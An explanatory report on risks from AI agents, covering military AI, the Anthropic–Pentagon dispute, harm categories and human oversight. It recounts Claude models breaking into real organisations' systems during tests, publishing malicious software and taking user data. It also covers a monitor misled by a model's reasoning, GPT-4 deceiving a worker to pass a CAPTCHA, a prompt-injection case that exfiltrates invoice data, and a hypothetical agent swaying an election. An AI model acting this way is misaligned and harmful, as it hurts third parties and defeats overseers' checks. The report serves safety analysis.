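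The speed of AI agents can be dangerous when both sides in a conflict use them. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical conflict between two states whose agents attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent might learn that bolder intrusions work better, and the defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Each would then provoke the other, and the conflict could become serious before any official had decided to escalate, even if neither agent malfunctioned. The essay compares this with the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall that cost about $1 trillion.

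### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute over who may set limits on military AI reached the courts. The US Defense Department had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

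The talks collapsed in February 2026. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to phase the products out. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label is meant to protect military systems from sabotage and had previously been associated with foreign adversaries.

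Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The company also says the government punished it for its public views on safety.

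The department replies that a private company should not constrain military action. Government lawyers said the restrictions left the department unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. They also said the designation followed from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from its opinions, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports.

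Both sides have a point. A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse halfway through a mission, and voters never chose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons when no US law bans them, and the department could have bought a different model. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department's demand for the right to decide is not evidence that it had planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

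In August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was illegal, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the legal question is what the company does. It found that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

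The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### The rules so far

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and it does not define how much judgment is appropriate. Because the directive is its own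 policy, the department can change it without asking Congress.

States have made clearer commitments about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons. Other countries can't easily verify these policy statements. The statements also cover only the final choice, so a government could keep its promise while an agent assessed the warning data, drew up the options and recommended one.

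Countries have spent more than a decade negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Countries compromised by agreeing to continue talks on possible rules until 2028 (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

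A group of government experts now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

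Supporters of a ban could bypass the consensus rule. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an agreement, and willing countries could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those treaties.

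## How do political and physical harms differ from harms that stay online?

Physical harm can be irreversible even when the error behind it is ordinary. If an out-of-date database entry sends a parcel to the wrong house, the customer can return it. Investigators believe that out-of-date information also led to the missile strike on the school at Minab, which cannot be undone.

A harm stays online if it affects only data, accounts, money or digital services. A harm is political if it changes a public decision or who gets to make one, and physical if it injures people or damages objects, buildings or land. The table compares typical cases.

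| | Online only | Political | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if there is a backup, but nobody can recall leaked data | A later vote can reverse a policy, but not everything it did in the meantime | People can rebuild a house but can't bring back the dead |
| How fast does it happen? | Usually within seconds | From minutes for an emergency order to years for a policy | Often within seconds of a machine moving |
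| How easy is it to notice and trace? | Victims may notice nothing for months, though logs can identify the cause | People see the decision but rarely what changed it | The damage is usually obvious, though finding the cause may take an investigation |
| How far does one error spread? | To every copy of the same software | To everyone a message or rule reaches | To machines that share software, and further if failures cascade |
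| Who bears it without having agreed? | People whose data someone else holds | Everyone under the decision, including people who never used the agent | Anyone nearby or downstream |

Democracies bind people to decisions they voted against, so imposing a decision on someone who disagrees isn't always unjust. People accept losing a vote because they accept the process. An AI agent that secretly distorts the process takes away their reason to accept the result.

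Some proposals for governing agents apply only to harm that people can reverse. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an agent affects contribute a special currency towards keeping it running or stopping it. Many small contributions count for more than one large one, so five supporters who give 4 units each outweigh an objector who gives 36. The result determines how much computing power the agent gets for the next period. The scheme excludes irreversible harm, for which the paper proposes a fixed safety limit that no amount of support can raise. That seems right, since stopping an agent later does not help someone it has already injured.

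### Three errors at the dam

Suppose the dam's agent makes one mistake in every 1,000 actions, whatever the kind of action. The table gives invented figures for three such mistakes and counts only financial harm.

| Mistake | Time until discovery | Total harm | Share that correction can repair | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong rainfall figure in a routine report | 30 days | $2,000 | 95% | $100 |
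| A warning that sends 1,000 households away from a safe river | 2 hours | $200,000 | 30% | $140,000 |
| A command that opens a gate too far and floods a campsite | 10 minutes | $5 million | 20% | $4 million |

The council discovers the gate error soonest, but that error causes the most lasting harm because the water does most of its damage in the first ten minutes. Correcting the report only means replacing a number. A second message can bring the families home but can't return their lost wages. Closing the gate protects only what the water hasn't reached. Insurance might pay the campsite owner, but the insurer would then bear the loss.

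If the agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions, the expected lasting harm is 10 cents per report, $140 per warning and $4,000 per gate command. A gate command would have to go wrong only once in 40 million times to carry as little risk as a report. The council would therefore learn very little about the danger from knowing that the agent is "99.9% accurate".

The number of actions also matters. If the agent writes 10,000 reports and sends 50 gate commands a year, the expected lasting harm is $1,000 from the reports and $200,000 from the gate commands. Averages like these can hide the risk of a single disaster that the town could not afford.

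### Where the categories overlap

The harm in the dam example could easily shift from one category to another. If councillors used the report's wrong rainfall figure to decide how full to keep the reservoir, the error could contribute to a flood the following winter. A few false warnings could lead residents to ignore a true one. However, a gate that opens a centimetre too far on a dry day probably harms nobody.

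Online acts can have physical effects through connected devices. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers' agents use software tools, found a group of actions that involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Sodium can catch fire on contact with water. But Anthropic warns that some actions in its data may have been simulated, so the finding doesn't prove that an agent moved a real container.

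An agent can also act in the physical world by getting people to carry out its instructions. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots, after claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the website for the model, and the task was entirely online. Current agents can send messages and make payments themselves, so one could hire a courier or a locksmith in the same way, and that person might not know that the instructions came from an AI system.

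Some online losses are permanent. If an agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, nobody can restore them, and once strangers have copied a medical record, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. Such losses are worse than many physical accidents, such as a robot vacuum scratching a chair.

Elections give people an unusual way to repair political harm. If an agent's slanted briefing leads the council to keep the reservoir too full, residents can elect new councillors, who can lower it. Suppose the agent also texts residents in a ward that the council's opponents would have won by 100 votes, and 60 of them switch sides as a result. Each switch moves the margin by two, so the council's candidate wins by 20, and the people who benefited from the agent decide whether to keep using it. A court might order a new vote, but only if somebody discovers and proves what happened.

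The council would therefore learn more about an action's risk by asking what it could cause than by asking whether it happens online.

### When models treated the real internet as a simulation

An agent that is careful only with real targets must be able to tell which targets are real. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September and examined the models' behaviour.

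Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is standard in tests of what a model can do.

| Model | How it treated the real systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | As part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another attempt |
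| Internal research model | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one company's systems | It stopped by itself |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Took user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's information | It used up its computing allowance |

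Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of it as real.

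Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

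Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. In replays, adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent that correctly identifies its actions as having real effects can therefore still do harm if it is wrong about what it is allowed to do.

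The internal research model decided to stop, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It did much better when its instructions included a way to give up without penalty, abandoning the task in every replay soon after its original target had gone offline. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work. Some of the harm might have been avoided if the models had been able to quit an impossible task.

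The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the companies' testing arrangements more than the models, since one outside partner built all four tests. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July, but by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems but not why Mythos 5 dismissed so much evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

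Now suppose engineers test the dam's agent on a computer model of the river and tell it that no real gate will move. If someone has left the real gates connected, an agent that trusts the instruction may open them all to see what happens. The agent could make the opposite mistake in normal operation if it took a strange gauge reading as a sign of a drill and ignored it. The engineers can't rule out either mistake by asking the agent whether the situation is real, but they can disconnect the gates before a test so that the agent can't move them.

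The incidents also show that online harm can go unnoticed for months, whereas the owner of a flooded campsite would know without a search that something had gone wrong. When Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations in late July, neither had detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic missed the fourth case, from January, until August. Logs eventually made all four traceable, but the wider search covered about 481 million records of model activity.

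The models' explanations could also mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. The system flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

Newer models behave better, though how much better is uncertain. In a simulation of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they correctly stated in their reasoning that the environment was fake. If a model can tell that a test is artificial, its behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do to a real system. But harmful behaviour in simulations still matters, because the original incidents happened when models mistook real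 systems for artificial ones.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and AI systems did much of the classification in its experiments. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access to the records. That investigation is separate from METR's November report on AI research at the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

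### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Most agent actions are much less dramatic. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message). Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

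The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and it understates how often a whole task includes an irreversible step. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is a 55% chance that at least one will be. Real actions aren't independent, since an agent that edits code all day may never send an email. But the share of tasks with an irreversible step could still be many times higher than 0.8%.

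An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no damage. An agent could also do serious harm with a reversible command, such as one that cuts off a hospital's electricity for an hour, because patients could die before an operator restores it. To measure risk, researchers would also need to know what each action affected and how soon someone could correct it.

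Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The proportion of irreversible actions may be higher in a warehouse or a waterworks. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic could not see safeguards or reviews that its customers had added elsewhere. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents that can make purchases for the general public.

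### What experts consider most severe

There are too few serious incidents to rank these risks by their record, so researchers have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts assessed 24 risks for the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments took no additional precautions:

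| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much, and the categories don't separate online, political and physical harm. Weapons and cyberattacks share one category, for example, and the dangerous capabilities category includes both persuasion and weapons design. The ranking therefore can't show whether political or physical harm is worse, but it suggests that experts take both seriously. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% included concentration of power,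 and 22.1% included disinformation and influence.

A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers any of these outcomes, not just a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for predicting how likely any of them is.

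With practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts' estimates fell for every risk, to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for concentration of power fell less, from 18% to 11%. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which gives them an advantage that is hard to reverse by technical means alone. The council election presents the same difficulty, because the people who gain from a harm also gain control over whether to correct it.

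The experts agreed more about who would be harmed. They rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public at most moderate responsibility for preventing them. They assigned most of it to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Airline passengers also depend on engineers and regulators to keep them safe, but aviation has mandatory standards and liability laws that give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. Saeri and colleagues describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

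## Do human checkpoints stop bad decisions?

Many safeguards against harmful agents depend on a person who can refuse, such as a user who approves an email, an engineer at a dam or a commander who orders a strike. These checkpoints stop some bad decisions, but in recent experiments people often approved harmful actions, especially when approval requests were frequent or showed little of what the agent had done earlier.

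Before today's agents existed, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) questioned whether human oversight works. Many laws let governments use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. Legislators relied heavily on this condition, but hardly anyone had examined whether people could oversee algorithms as required. Green warned that if they can't, such a law reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its problems.

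### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the dam's agent wakes the duty engineer at 2 a.m. to ask for approval to release a lot of water. The request is a mistake because a broken gauge shows the river higher than it is.

The engineer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary of the gauge, the engineer can check the agent's reasoning but not the false number behind it. A camera on the river would expose the error. The engineer also needs time to look at the footage and must know how high the river should be after that much rain.

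Human reviewers also need the authority to refuse, which an engineer lacks if the only choices are "open now" and "open in ten minutes." The system that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz designed to limit agents' control over options therefore includes "no action" as a possible outcome.

Finally, refusing must be as easy for the engineer as approving. If the council requires a written explanation for refusals but not for approvals, a tired engineer will probably approve.

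Meeting most of these conditions may not be enough. A remote worker could have kept a Waymo car waiting, but wrongly told it that a school bus had no active signals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that reviewers need to be mentally engaged enough to contest what the machine proposes. Automation bias may make that the hardest condition to meet.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can cause two kinds of error. An engineer might ignore rising water because the agent has raised no alarm, or might approve a release because the agent recommends it. The experiments below mostly measure the second kind.

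*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a well-known earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

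Training people to use AI doesn't fully protect their decisions from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

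Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, some without AI and others with a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), people in one experiment who consulted a correct chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one, while those who consulted a wrong one were 15 points less accurate. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

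Specialists have done much better in some studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

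Officers in training also resisted bad advice fairly well. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point seven to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% among 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians took the test three years earlier, so the academy's training may not explain the whole difference.

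Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed. A reviewer who distrusts every recommendation would stop harmful actions but also many useful ones, so a good checkpoint has to help reviewers tell them apart.

Results probably differ between studies partly because of how much participants cared. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers judged something they had no stake in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work.

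### When agents ask for approval

A programming agent may ask its user for permission a hundred times a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

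Anthropic tested how carefully 1,053 paid testers checked approval requests. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was promoting that check when it published the results. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people might be more careful in real work.

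A study of real work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of code written by humans fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

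Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. People who approve fewer actions may still be supervising, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

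Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful action if the request looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

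Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
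| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although the study was too small to show that the last screen was better than the full log. The facts in the last two screens came from a separate recorder, so reviewers didn't have to trust the agent's account. Even with the best screen, they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

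These volunteers caught many more harmful actions than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were harmful, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones. Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary work, so an office that tests its reviewers on a batch with many harmful requests may overestimate how many they will catch.

### A thousand actions a day

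Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. The table shows how many of the harmful actions would get past different reviewers. With two reviewers, either can block an action.

| Reviewers | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One who catches 70% | 7 | 3 |
| One tired reviewer who catches 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Two who each catch 70%, with independent errors | 9.1 | 0.9 |
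| Two who each catch 70% but miss the same actions | 7 | 3 |
| Two tired reviewers with independent errors | 5.1 | 4.9 |

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if both rely on the agent's summary, the second may add nothing. Reviewers can also become less careful when they know someone else is checking. If each then catches only 50% of harmful actions, 25% get through (0.5 × 0.5), which is hardly better than the 30% that one careful reviewer would miss.

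Reviewers also block harmless actions. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused about 14% of them. At that rate, one reviewer would refuse about 139 of the 990 harmless actions each day while stopping seven harmful ones. Two reviewers with independent errors would refuse about 258 harmless actions. Coworkers whose work is blocked may well press the reviewers to approve more.

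Time is a problem too. At 33 seconds per action, reviewing all 1,000 would take more than nine hours without a break.

### Comparing designs

An office could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, including 4 of the 10 harmful ones. A reviewer then has more than nine minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If the extra time keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 70%, an average of 1.2 irreversible harmful actions get through, along with all six reversible ones. If the same person reviews all 1,000 actions and fatigue lowers the catch rate to 30%, an average of 2.8 irreversible and 4.2 reversible harmful actions get through. The totals are almost the same, but reviewing only irreversible actions lets through less than half as many harmful actions that can't be undone.

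This depends on correctly identifying irreversible actions. The invoice example shows why that is difficult. Copying data into a file can be reversed, but it prepares for an email that can't be. Anthropic no longer asks most Claude Code users to approve each action, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For slow political decisions, a council could require a week between an agent's recommendation and the vote. Councillors would have time to consult someone else, and waiting would usually do little harm. But a delay doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well. The code reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they commented less in the later ones. The work was probably waiting in a queue during the extra hours.

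Councillors could also write down their preferred reservoir level before reading the agent's advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with it. Kahn and colleagues' participants all judged first, which may have helped them resist wrong advice, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Judging first doesn't remove the agent's influence. In the experiment where people acted as mayors, they submitted a first budget before talking with the biased chatbot and still moved money in the direction of its bias.

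A second reviewer can also be an AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT on six cases, and its advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested the reminder and ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The ratings would presumably help less if the other models made the same errors as ChatGPT.

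Yu and colleagues suggest rotating human reviewers and checking a person's work after a long run of approvals, but they tested neither idea. The council could also audit the agent's past advice regularly, because people's use of a system changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges initially adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned towards their old habits. Residents could also have a right to appeal decisions that harm them. Appeals suit decisions that an office can reverse, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

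Nobody can spend 33 seconds approving each movement of a robot's arm, so fast physical decisions need other safeguards. People can decide in advance where the robot may go and how fast, have automatic devices enforce those limits, and keep a button that stops the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance "over the loop". A supervisor in that position can improve the rules for future operation but can't prevent a collision that is half a second away.

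Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. When a council fails to vote, the old policy usually continues, and there is time to call another meeting. But at the dam, keeping the gates shut until someone approves could flood the town. The council should decide before the storm which releases the agent may make if the engineer can't be reached.

### The case against full autonomy

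Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, which can write and run code without preset limits. Their case has roughly four steps:

1. Language models make errors and behave inconsistently.
2. As people give an agent more control, its errors can compound over more steps.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.
4. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

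The paper acknowledges that an agent that needs less guidance could save its user time or help a blind person cross a busy staircase. It draws on an analysis of products and earlier research, but has no measured accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. It therefore gives reasons to expect that more autonomy brings greater risk, but doesn't estimate how much greater.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of system. It defines fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A programming agent that works unattended overnight on a task from its user would not meet this definition, but it might meet Mitchell and colleagues' if nothing limits the code it can write and run. A law against "full autonomy" would have to specify which definition applies.

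Human control may add little safety. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap. But if the check explains much of the gap, requiring a person to approve every action could make an agent more dangerous.

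This is a good argument against approving everything by hand, but a weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues. An agent that can't get past an automatic check still works within limits that people set. The results therefore support replacing some human approvals with other controls, but provide little evidence about an agent with no controls.

Critics can also point to the drawbacks of oversight. A sailor who must approve every shot may respond too slowly to save the ship, and panellists at the Oxford symposium thought that constant approval defeats the purpose of an agent. Anthropic reports that, at companies that adopted Claude's automatic mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. The benefits of reducing oversight count for more where mistakes do little harm. An agent that rewrites a copy of a program can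 be allowed far more errors than one that controls a dam or selects people for investigation.

### Who gets the blame?

A reviewer who can't realistically stop a bad decision may still take the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, people blame the nurse for not catching it. The paper also cites the crash of Air France flight 447, where the pilots appeared to be the only ones who had failed because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised.

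Experiments suggest that people readily assign blame this way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system shared responsibility for an error, people shifted responsibility towards the person, even when judging themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Restricting their possible responses with decision software made no difference to how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer.

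If reviewers take the blame for an agent's mistakes, a company could hire a low-paid reviewer instead of fixing an unreliable agent. But making nobody responsible would be worse, since some accountability seems to improve checking. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Blame after a disaster is a poor substitute for that feedback because it comes too late for the reviewer to learn from it.

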